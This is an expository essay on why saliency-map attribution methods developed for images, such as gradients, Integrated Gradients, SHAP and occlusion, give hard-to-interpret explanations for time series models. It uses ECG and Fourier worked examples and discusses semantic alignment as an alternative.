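# Why saliency maps made for images explain time series models poorly

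## Time series models and saliency maps

A saliency map gives each part of a machine learning model's input a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the model's output. Computer vision researchers developed the technique for image classifiers, where the parts are pixels, and others applied it to text, where the parts are words. In the late 2010s researchers began to apply it to time series such as heartbeats, brain recordings and readings from industrial sensors. In a time series, each part is usually a single measurement. Critics object that a single measurement rarely means anything on its own, so a map can be numerically correct and still fail to show what the model computes.

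### Time series and their models

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, taken by a sensor at regular intervals. Each measurement is one time point. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second, in hertz (Hz), so a window of $L$ seconds at a sampling rate $f_s$ holds $n = f_s \cdot L$ time points. Many instruments record several quantities at once, each called a channel. A standard clinical electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity from the skin, has twelve channels, called leads. With $d$ channels, the model's input is a grid of $n \times d$ numbers.

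Models that take such a grid as input have three main tasks. A classifier assigns a probability to each of several labels, a regressor estimates a quantity, and a forecaster predicts how the series will continue. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) covers one example of each: detecting epileptic seizures in brain recordings, estimating heart rate from a wearable sensor, and forecasting with a large general-purpose model that had no extra training for the task.

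Many of these models are convolutional neural networks, which slide short patterns of weights, called filters, along the series. At every position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by its weights and adds up the results. A function called a ReLU then sets negative sums to zero. Further layers repeat the process on the previous layer's results, and the last layers combine everything into the output, often after averaging over the whole window.

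Engineers also describe a series by its frequencies. The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of regular waves, with one coefficient for each frequency. The coefficient gives the wave's amplitude (its height) and its phase (where in its cycle it starts). Take the four values 3, 1, −1, 1. They are the sum of a constant 1 and a single wave of amplitude 2 that goes through one full cycle in the window. Delay that wave by one step and the values become 1, 3, 1, −1. All four numbers have changed, yet the constant and the amplitude are what they were, and only the phase has moved, by a quarter of a cycle. For a series $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$ the coefficient of the wave with $k$ cycles per window is

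$$X_k = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} x_t \, e^{-2\pi i k t / n},$$

a complex number whose size is proportional to the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. Every time point enters into every coefficient. Nothing gets lost on the way, since the inverse transform adds the waves together again and returns the original series.

### A heartbeat and its map

A normal heartbeat on an ECG has three parts. The P wave is a small bump when the upper chambers activate, the QRS complex is a sharp spike when the lower chambers activate, and the T wave is a broader bump as the lower chambers recover. Suppose one channel records a single beat lasting 0.8 seconds at 100 Hz. The model receives 80 numbers. The QRS complex lasts about a tenth of a second, so it accounts for roughly ten of them.

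A time-domain saliency map of this beat is another list of 80 numbers, one for each time point. Software usually draws it as colour over the curve. *ECG-IMN* (2026), which studies models for 12-lead recordings at 100 Hz, uses red for the parts of the signal that raised the predicted probability of a heart attack, with more opaque red for larger contributions.

How the map of our single beat should look depends on the diagnosis. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *GRAIL* that cardiologists recognise left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, chiefly by the voltage of the QRS complex. If a model relied on the same sign, we would hope to see the ten or so time points of the QRS spike in strong red and the rest of the curve pale. But the map itself only gives information of the form "sample 137 was important", to use their example.

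### How the methods compute the scores

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the input and $f(x)$ for the output under study, for instance the score for one diagnosis. The oldest of the methods in common use takes the gradient, that is, the slope of the output with respect to each input value:

$$s_i = \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) derives the saliency map from the linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, in which the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the slopes of the network's output with respect to each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. The map therefore measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would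 change if a pixel changed slightly, rather than how much the pixel's present value contributed to the output.

Multiplying the slope by the value brings the present value in:

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is a first-order estimate of how much the output changes because $x_i$ has its actual value instead of zero. The paper also describes a weakness that both formulas share. Networks contain functions that go flat, and where a function is flat its slope is zero, even if the input did much to bring it to that flat region.

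*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $x$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both methods give $x$ no credit, although it is the only input.

Their remedy is Integrated Gradients (IG). It requires a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing here". The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the slopes along the way:

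$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the score is 1, which is the whole of the change in output. This holds in general and has the name completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

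The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. In practice a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan et al. report that 20 to 300 evaluations are enough. For images they use a black image as the baseline. Rezaei and Liu (2025) stress in *Explanation Space* that a signal often has no such obvious baseline.

IG scores are easy to interpret for a linear model. In our heartbeat, three time points around the tip of the spike have values 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3 millivolts, and we use the model $f(x) = 0.5x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3$. Its slopes $w_i$ are the same everywhere, so the integral drops out and the IG score is $w_i (x_i - x'_i)$. The table gives the scores for two baselines, a flat line at zero and an invented "average beat" with values 0.1, 0.8 and −0.2.

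| | Time point 1 | Time point 2 | Time point 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | |
| Gradient (absolute) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | |
| IG, flat baseline | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.75 |
| IG, average-beat baseline | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The model's output is 2.75 for the beat, 0 for the flat line and 1.85 for the average beat. The IG scores therefore sum to 2.75 with the flat baseline and 0.90 with the average beat as baseline, as completeness requires. The first set explains why the output is higher than for no signal, and the second why it is higher than for an ordinary beat. Time point 1 scores 0 in the second set because its value equals the average. With the flat baseline, gradient times input gives the same scores as IG, but only because the model is linear and the baseline is zero.

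Occlusion uses no slopes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and watched the classifier's output. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball in the picture stayed visible the network's top answer became "tennis ball". As a formula, the score of part $i$ is

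$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with part $i$ replaced by some neutral value. On a signal, the grey square turns into a single time point or a short stretch set to zero, to the mean or to something else.

Occlusion removes one part at a time and leaves the others in place, which can mislead when parts work together. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by trying every combination. The features are players, the output is the payout, and a player's share is the average change in payout when that player joins a group:

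$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \big]$$

$F$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $f(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $S$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its SHAP method on this formula, taking $f(S)$ to be the expected output given the features in $S$. The scores then sum to the difference between the actual output and the average output. For a linear model with independent features, each score is $w_i (x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, which matches the last row of the table if the average beat is the mean of the data. Our 80 time points form $2^{80}$ groups, more than a million billion billion, which is too many to compute, so software has to sample or approximate.

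The methods give different scores once features interact. Sundararajan and his co-authors consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs at 1 and 3 and the baseline at zero for both. IG gives all the credit to the first input, since it alone limits the output. Shapley values give each input one half. Occlusion would give each input 1, because removing either brings the output down to zero, so the scores would add up to twice the output. Sundararajan and his co-authors call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer IG's answer to the Shapley one. They also argue that IG is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of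 axioms that uniquely identify IG.

LIME and Grad-CAM are also common. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input and uses that model's coefficients as scores. Grad-CAM computes its scores from the last convolutional layer, so it marks approximate regions instead of exact positions.

### From images to signals

These formulas don't require $x$ to be an image. The networks are similar too. In *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification*, Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2020) call the convolutional networks for images and for time series "essentially the same" and think this is probably why the transfer was so easy.

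*Detecting and interpreting myocardial infarction using fully convolutional neural networks* (Strodthoff and Strodthoff, 2018) is an early medical example of borrowing directly from image analysis. Strodthoff and Strodthoff trained networks to recognise heart attacks from eight ECG channels. They cut the recordings into four-second windows and reduced each channel to 192 time points, which they called "pixels". The networks detected 93.3% of the heart attacks and correctly identified 89.7% of the healthy recordings. The saliency maps highlighted regions in particular channels, and some of these matched signs that cardiologists use, which gave other researchers a fair reason to follow the same approach.

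In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) applied five methods from the image and text literature to ten time series datasets. To make this possible, "time points get converted to features", which they described as a workaround. They drew the scores as a heat map over a line plot and found the heat maps hard to interpret. For recordings with several channels, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, used a grid with one score for every channel at every time step.

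By 2022 there were enough methods to need sorting. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, reviewed the field and grouped the explanations by the portion of the series they refer to, and their grouping has become the usual one:

- Explanations based on time points attach a score to every measured value. The saliency methods above belong here when their features are time points. So do methods that read off a network's attention weights, the internal numbers that set how strongly it draws on each part of the input.
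- Explanations based on subsequences point to stretches of the series. The best-known kind is the shapelet, a short stretch whose shape marks the class. A classifier can measure how closely a new series matches each shapelet and decide on those distances.
- Explanations based on instances use the series as a whole. They may show a typical example of the class, or a similar series that the model would classify differently, or they may cite a property computed from the entire recording.

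The review's categories are not strictly separate. For example, LEFTIST cuts the series into segments and scores them with LIME or SHAP, and the reviewers place it somewhere between methods based on time points and those based on subsequences.

Researchers have since adapted these methods to time series. *TIMING* (2025) is a version of IG for time series, and *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) treats "temporally-aware" attribution as a separate family alongside gradient, perturbation and attention methods. The original methods are also still used. A survey of ECG work in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) lists recent studies that rely on LIME, IG, SHAP and Grad-CAM. The form of the explanations has changed less than the way they are calculated. According to *Temporal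 Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), gradient methods still produce a grid in which each cell has its own score. Menadjiev et al. likewise find that most explanation methods for time series score individual time steps, while a smaller group scores windows or segments.

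## The argument: pixels and words can carry meaning, single time points rarely do

Scoring every measurement suits a model that takes a grid of measurements as input, but critics doubt that it suits the person reading the map. Kechris and colleagues make the usual argument that in images and text, the scored features often coincide with units people understand, which makes a map easy to inspect. In a time series, neighbouring time points need not form a coherent concept, and predictions often depend on a frequency or on one of several overlapping sources in the recording. They write that highlighting time points is then hard to interpret and "may obscure the mechanisms driving a model's decision".

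The paper makes both a weak and a strong version of the claim. Its formal proposition is only that the time domain is "not always informative", which one good example can establish, and the paper gives one, a small hand-built network. The abstract goes further and calls the insights from other explanation domains "impossible to achieve" with time-domain saliency, which one example cannot show.

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an essay for a machine learning conference, that a clinician may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" but can work with "onset of tachycardia", the moment the heart starts to race. Similarly, an engineer understands accumulated thermal stress in a machine, but not the activations of hidden units. They add that an importance score reduces the model's reasoning to a single number, so people don't know what to change to get a different prediction.

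### Two claims and a separate fault

These passages make two claims without separating them. The first, the unit claim, is that a single time point means little to a person, so a score attached to it also means little. The second, the mechanism claim, is that the map doesn't show what the model computed from the highlighted points, even if they are exactly the ones the model relied on.

Either claim can be true without the other. In the heartbeat example, the model is linear, $f(x) = 0.5x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3$. With a flat baseline, the IG scores are the three terms of the sum, so anyone who knows the model is linear can see the whole computation. The mechanism claim is therefore false here, but the unit claim still holds because "time point 2" has no medical meaning. The reverse happens when a map marks the QRS complex. Every cardiologist can name that unit, but the map doesn't show whether the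 model used the spike's height, its width or its distance from the previous spike, which point to different heart conditions.

De Felice and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of opacity. A model is structurally opaque if people can't follow its computations, and semantically opaque if its computations use variables that mean nothing to its users. They stress that a model can have one problem without the other.

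Suppose, for example, that three neighbouring time points all have the value 1 and the baseline is 0. One model adds the three values, a second adds their squares, and a third multiplies them together and triples the result.

| Model | IG scores at (1, 1, 1) | Output at (1, 1, 1) | Output at (−1, −1, −1) | Output at (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
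| Three times the product | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

All three maps are correct, complete and identical, but the models compute different things. The sum measures the level of the signal, the sum of squares measures its energy and ignores its sign, and the product needs all three points at once. Shapley values would not distinguish the models either, because the three points play interchangeable roles in each. Maps for other inputs would, such as (−1, −1, −1), where the sum gives each point a score of −1 and the sum of squares gives each point +1. A reader can therefore learn more from many maps than from one, but has to choose which inputs to compare.

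Both claims are separate from a more familiar fault, which is that a method highlights the wrong points. Ismail and colleagues found an example of this when they gave the same multichannel series to one network as an image and to another as a sequence. Gradient maps scored the informative cells highest for an ordinary convolutional network, but for a network designed for sequences, the scores were biased towards the time axis and did not single those cells out.

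Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether a saliency map stays the same when only the signal's position changes. They placed each recording at the top, middle or bottom of a larger frame filled with random noise, trained networks on all three versions, and compared how the maps ranked the cells of the original recording. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On electricity demand data, integrated gradients (IG) averaged 0.85 with an LSTM, a network that reads the series step by step, but only 0.03 with a transformer, which relates all positions to each other through attention. Some of that disagreement may come from the transformer itself, if it processes the same signal differently in different positions.

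Switching to the best saliency method doesn't easily solve this problem. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Don't get me wrong*, compared nine methods on six datasets with five measures of quality, and none was consistently best.

Better methods could in principle fix misplaced scores, but even a perfect method would still mark time points and leave out what the model did with them. How often a method finds the right points therefore neither supports nor undermines the unit claim or the mechanism claim.

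### Semantic alignment

De Felice and colleagues want to change the models rather than the saliency maps. Their requirement, which they call semantic alignment, has one part for variables and one for mechanisms.

The variables inside the model must match concepts that the user knows. Write $U_t$ for an internal variable at time $t$, $C_t$ for the concept, and $x_{\le t}$ for the series so far. Alignment means

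$$P(U_t = C_t \mid x_{\le t}) = 1.$$

Users may also want to forecast concepts that change over time. For these, the model's prediction for the next step must also match the concept's next value. Otherwise, a variable that begins as "thermal stress" could come to represent something else as the model runs forward.

For mechanisms, the user specifies which relations between variables are acceptable. If $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ are two variables and $\mathcal{M}^{(h)}$ is the set of relations that the person accepts, then

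$$P(V_{\text{out}} \mid V_{\text{in}}) \in \mathcal{M}^{(h)}.$$

Their example is an engineer who monitors a machine for signs of failure. She thinks in terms of overheating (the temperature is above a critical limit), thermal stress (total heat exposure so far) and wear. If a model represented all three correctly but connected them through a dense neural network, she could read each value but not see how one affects another. Another model could follow a simple linear rule that respects the physics, but apply it to internal numbers that correspond to nothing she knows. An aligned model would use her three concepts and, for instance, never let accumulated stress go down.

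People often argue that explanations added after training are good enough if they reveal something of the model's reasoning. De Felice and colleagues answer that such explanations leave users to relate them to their own concepts, with no guarantee that this is possible. They grant that the explanations can help people debug models, form hypotheses and notice when a model relies on a spurious pattern. Another objection is the effort of labeling concepts in the training data. They suggest that language models could propose and annotate concepts, and that experts might label time steps only at regular intervals.

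The proposal consists of an argument and a design, with no experiments on time series. No trained network is likely to match a human concept with probability one, and experts may disagree about which relations to accept, so the definition is more useful as a standard for comparison than as a strict requirement. A time-domain saliency map does not guarantee that either part of the definition is met.

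### Words, pixels and time points compared

A word has a meaning independent of any model. If a saliency map highlights "dull" in a film review that a model classified as negative, the reader can immediately guess why. The guess may be wrong, since separate scores for "never" and "dull" don't show how the model combined them in "never dull", but the reader at least starts from something meaningful.

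A single pixel has no meaning of that kind, because nobody can tell from one grey dot whether it belongs to a dog or to the pavement. Kechris and colleagues list pixels next to words as units people can interpret, but people interpret patches of pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and the eye groups them without effort, so we see high scores scattered over a dog's face as a highlight on the face.

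A stretch of signal carries meaning the way an image patch does only for a reader who recognizes its shapes. Cardiologists know the parts of a heartbeat, so a map that marks a T wave may be as clear to them as a dog's face in a photo is to everyone else. Most people can't name anything in half a second of engine vibration. Studies of readers are needed to measure how well people interpret highlighted signals, but there are reasons to expect them to have difficulty.

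One reason single time points rarely carry meaning is that each can be a sum of signals from several sources. Kechris and colleagues use the example of a wrist sensor that measures the pulse with light and also picks up arm movement. If the heart contributes 0.4 to a sample and the arm 0.5, the sensor records 0.9, and the saliency map gives that sample a single score that doesn't separate the two. They point out that in a photograph, the nearer object blocks the one behind it, so each pixel carries information about only one object. This holds for ordinary photographs, but an X-ray adds up everything the beam passed through, so its pixels mix sources much as the wrist sensor does.

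Balestra and colleagues note that the rows and columns of an image have equivalent roles, and that reordering either can change what the image means. In a grid of channels and time points, only the time order carries meaning, because the channels could be listed in any order. A patch of colour across three neighbouring channels may therefore look like an object only because of how the software sorted them.

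The saliency map of a small photograph is easier to read than that of an ECG, even though it holds more scores, because the eye reduces the photograph to a few objects. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a map of about 50,000 scores. A ten-second ECG at 100 Hz has 1,000 time points in each of its twelve channels, so its map holds 12,000. The number of scores therefore can't be the only problem, though some researchers blame it. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) warns that importance maps of long sequences "can quickly become daunting" to analyse. In *InteDisUX*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call maps packed with time points impractical, since people prefer explanations that are simple as well as informative, and they score whole segments instead.

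Even a feature with a definite location can be hard to see. Rezaei and Liu built artificial series in which a small local pattern determined the class, while the series as a whole drifted over a much larger range. In a plot, a highlight in exactly the right place would have marked what looked like an ordinary bit of curve. When they replaced each value with its difference from the previous one, the drift largely disappeared and the pattern became clearly visible.

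### When "where?" is a useful question

A saliency map answers the question "where?". Whether that helps depends on what decides the class.

| Deciding feature | Example | Is "where?" useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapelet | One misshapen heartbeat | Yes, since the reader can look at the shape in the marked place |
| Level in an interval | High electricity use in the evening | Yes, though the direction (high or low) matters too |
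| How often a pattern recurs | Extra heartbeats per minute | Partly, since each occurrence has a place but the number does not |
| Frequency | The hum of a worn bearing | Only if the rhythm starts or stops during the recording |
| Trend | A slow rise in temperature | Hardly, since the rise belongs to the whole stretch |

The engineer's concepts fall on different sides of this table. Overheating happens at a particular time, so marking the hot minutes would be a good explanation. But thermal stress builds up over the machine's whole history, so a map could mark every warm period without showing that the total was what mattered.

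Saliency maps only partly explain how a model uses recurring patterns. If a map marks four extra heartbeats in one minute, the reader can count them but can't tell whether the model needed all four or would have given the same answer with only one.

In *What about the Latent Space?*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) distinguish mainly between shapelets and what they call latent features, using frequency, phase shift and amplitude as the latent features. They suggest looking first at the map's appearance. If it highlights only one segment, the model has probably found a shapelet. If the map makes no sense, they recommend looking at a similar series from the other class, where a shifted or taller peak may be obvious. A single highlighted segment is a more reliable clue than a map that makes no sense, because the latter can also occur when the saliency method has scored the wrong points.

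Some latent features, such as amplitude and phase shift, are visible in the time series. The amplitude of a single wave is visible at its peaks, and a phase shift moves those peaks. A map that marks the peaks therefore directs the reader to a sensible part of the series, even though the model may be responding to the whole wave.

A trend is less forgiving, as a short calculation shows. The usual estimate of a slope is a weighted sum of all the values,

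$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_t (t - \bar t)\, x_t}{\sum_t (t - \bar t)^2},$$

where $\bar t$ is the middle of the time window. For five time points the weights are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Let a model compute exactly this and give it the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then the same series raised by 10. Both rise by 1 per step, so the output is 1 each time. The table gives the IG scores.

| Series and baseline | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Sum |
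|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, zero baseline | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 11 to 15, zero baseline | −2.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Either series, baseline at its own mean | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With the zero baseline, the first map makes it look as though the last value accounts for nearly all of the output. Raising the whole series changes the scores a lot, even though the trend and the output stay the same. The mean is a better baseline and gives a stable map, but that map marks the two ends as important and the middle as unimportant. Although every row is correct, none of them shows that the series is rising.

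How often each kind of feature decides the outcome depends on the field. In an earlier paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* (2023), Schröder and her co-authors write that people commonly assume medical signals, such as brain recordings, are related to frequency. Rezaei and Liu found examples of both kinds. On FordA, a dataset of sensor recordings, a frequency map concentrated on a few components, while the time-domain map of the same model was complex and hard to follow.

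On a recording of household electricity use, the time-domain map was clearer than the frequency map by Rezaei and Liu's own measure, at 0.80 against 0.40. The measure runs from 0 for evenly spread scores to 1 for a single non-zero score. Shannon entropy, a more common measure, slightly favoured frequency on the same example. Rezaei and Liu argue that entropy is misleading here because many tiny scores add up in the longer time-domain map. Both measures capture how concentrated a map is, but a concentrated map can still mark something the reader can't name.

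### Pixels are not concepts either

Much of the critics' argument also applies to images, and this is the most serious objection to treating time series as a special case. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) argues that pixel values don't correspond to the high-level concepts that people understand. It gives the hypothetical example of saliency maps for two cat pictures, with brighter ears in one of them. A viewer can't conclude from these maps how important ears are for the label "cat". They would have to go through the maps picture by picture, with no way to query the method about ears.

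Their alternative starts with the concept. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records how one layer of the network responds to each. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of responses. The direction at right angles to its dividing boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector. For any zebra photograph, the analyst then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra":

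$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's response to the picture, $h$ is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and $v$ is the concept vector. The share of zebra photographs with a positive $S$ measures how consistently stripes raise the zebra score. This relates a named concept to a whole class without producing a map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same reason for preferring this method: people want to know whether "glass" or "paper" mattered, and pixel scores don't relate to such concepts.

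Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell anyone what it does with that part. She shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so any explanation they give for the first label applies equally to the second. This similarity partly reflects a weakness of particular methods, which tend to highlight edges whatever the label. But her argument doesn't depend on the maps being alike, because even a map confined to the dog's face wouldn't show whether the network used the colour of the fur, the shape of the ears or the eyes.

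If Kim and colleagues and Rudin are right, images are a poor standard for judging time series. The critics can reply that the difference is one of degree. Zebra stripes are a repeating pattern, the spatial equivalent of a frequency, and although no single pixel is striped, anyone who looks at the highlighted patch sees the stripes. A clean wave in a plot is just as easy to recognise. But many real recordings contain several overlapping waves and some noise, and highlighting a stretch of the recording doesn't show which of them mattered.

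This reply works for the claim that pixels and words can carry meaning but single time points rarely do. Almost everyone sees objects in patches of a photograph, whereas reading signals requires training, and for some signals even training may not help. The claim is strong for overlapping vibrations but weak for a heartbeat read by a cardiologist.

The reply answers the mechanism claim much less well, because that claim is an objection to saliency maps in general, whether of husky photographs or heartbeats. Changing the explanation domain doesn't remove it. If a map attributes most of a prediction to a 4 Hz wave, an engineer can name that unit but still can't tell whether the model measured the wave's amplitude, checked that it exceeded some threshold or compared it with a wave at another frequency. Kechris and colleagues, who favour such maps, acknowledge that the maps provide only significance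 scores, which take expertise to interpret. They also warn that a badly chosen domain can produce clean-looking maps that mislead.

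## What calculation shows about highlighting a repeating pattern

If the critics are right, time-domain maps should do worst on a repeating wave, a case simple enough to work out by hand. The calculation uses a model we specify ourselves instead of a trained network, so we know everything the model computes and can check whether the saliency method found the right points.

### A model that measures one frequency

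Take eight samples of one cosine cycle, $x_t = \cos(2\pi t/8)$, and a model that outputs the power of the wave with one cycle per window. Power is the squared size of the Fourier coefficient:

$$f(x) = |X_1|^2$$

For this series $X_1 = 4$, so the output is 16. At the input itself, the slope of the output with respect to $x_t$ is $8\cos(2\pi t/8)$. It shrinks steadily to zero on the way back to a flat-zero baseline, so its average along the path of Integrated Gradients (IG) is half that. Multiplying the average slope by the sample's value gives

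$$\mathrm{IG}_t = 4\cos^2(2\pi t/8).$$

The first row of the table holds these scores. The other rows change where the wave starts, the level of the flat baseline, or whether a second wave is present. None of these changes affects the model's output: in all four rows it is 16, and the scores add up to 16.

| Series and baseline | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
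| Cosine, baseline 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cosine a quarter cycle later, baseline 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cosine, flat baseline at −1 | 8 | 4.83 | 0 | −0.83 | 0 | −0.83 | 0 | 4.83 |
| Cosine plus a wave with two cycles, baseline 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the wave shifts by a quarter cycle, the peaks and zeros of the map swap places. Someone comparing the first two maps could conclude that the model relied on different moments in the two recordings, although the model measured the same thing in both and returned the same number. Averaged over all starting points, the score is 2 at every moment, which fairly describes a model that relies on no moment more than any other.

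The third row shows the baseline problem again. A flat line has no power at this frequency at any level, but using −1 as the baseline reduces the trough's score to zero and doubles the crest's.

The last row poses the biggest problem for time-domain saliency. The added wave has no effect on the model's output, but it changes the map because IG multiplies each slope by the sample's full value, including the part that comes from the wave.

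If the credit goes to frequencies instead, all four rows have the same map: 16 for the wave with one cycle and 0 for everything else. (A real-valued series has two mirror-image coefficients for such a wave, counted together here.)

Switching to Shapley values doesn't help, because they produce the same four time-domain maps. This model consists only of squares and products of two samples, and both methods divide each product equally between its two samples. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) proves that the two methods agree for wider families of functions, with linear models as the trivial case.

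The map also shows the wrong frequency. Crests and troughs both score 4, so there are two highlights per cycle, and a reader who counted them would get twice the true frequency. Taking the Fourier transform of the map wouldn't help, because the scores equal $2 + 2\cos(2 \cdot 2\pi t/8)$. This is a constant plus a wave with two cycles, with no component at the frequency the model measures.

A different model can produce the same map, as with the sum and the sum of squares earlier. A model that outputs four times the sum of the squared samples matches the power model's output and all eight of its scores for the first series. But for a wave with two cycles, it still outputs 16, while the power model outputs 0.

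In longer recordings, each sample gets a smaller share of the credit. In a window of 1,000 samples, a wave of height 1 has a Fourier coefficient of size 500. Setting one crest to zero lowers that to 499, which reduces the power at that frequency by $1 - (499/500)^2$, or 0.4%. For a slow wave, zeroing the hundred highest-scored samples still leaves about 64% of that power, while removing the frequency itself leaves none.

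The map's scores are correct, since zeroing a crest lowers the output more than zeroing a sample near a zero crossing. On a clean plot, evenly spaced highlights might well lead a reader to suspect a rhythm. But the reader would have to think of that themselves, which the third and fourth maps would make harder.

### A network built from two filters

Neural networks do not usually compute squared Fourier coefficients, so Kechris and colleagues use a small, hand-built convolutional network as their example. Each input is a single wave of height 1, with a frequency near 1 Hz in the first class and near 4 Hz in the second. A low-pass filter keeps frequencies below 2.5 Hz, and a high-pass filter keeps those above. The network passes each filter's output through a ReLU and averages the result over the window. The larger average determines the class.

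The averaging works only because of the ReLU. A filter turns a wave of amplitude $a$ into a wave of the same frequency with amplitude $ab$, where $b$ is the filter's gain at that frequency. The average of this wave over whole cycles is zero, whatever its size. Once the ReLU has cut off the negative half, the average is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} ab\cos\theta \, d\theta = \frac{ab}{\pi}.$$

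Each channel thus measures the wave's strength after filtering. The first filter passes the 1 Hz wave and blocks the 4 Hz wave, and the second does the reverse.

In the time-domain maps, highlights recur at regular intervals, and Kechris and colleagues comment that it is "not exactly clear" how the highlighted input leads to the output. For ideal filters the scores can be derived, leaving aside the ends of the window. A sample at phase $\theta$ of the wave gets a score proportional to

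$$\cos\theta\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\cos\theta\right) \quad \text{or} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}|\cos\theta|,$$

the first for the low-pass channel with a 1 Hz wave and the second for the high-pass channel with a 4 Hz wave. In the first map the crests score about eight times as much as the troughs, and in the second they score the same. The difference arises because a low-pass filter lets a constant level through and a high-pass filter blocks it. So the maps do contain a trace of the mechanism, but only someone who had already done the derivation would recognise it.

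The frequency map has a single bar, at 1 Hz for the first class and at 4 Hz for the second. Kechris and colleagues give its height in closed form. For a wave of amplitude $a_j$ at frequency $\xi_j$, a filter with weights $w_n$ and a zero baseline,

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = \frac{a_j b_j}{\pi}, \qquad b_j = \Big|\sum_n w_n e^{-2\pi i \xi_j n / f_s}\Big|.$$

They conclude that this map is much easier to interpret and fits the known mechanism better. The formula supports this conclusion, but the single bar is weaker evidence than it looks. Each frequency's score includes as a factor the difference between its coefficients in the input and the baseline. If the input is one pure wave and the baseline is zero, that factor is zero for every other frequency. Completeness then requires the one frequency present to receive the entire output, whatever the model does, so even a model that read only the first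 sample would produce the same bar in the same place.

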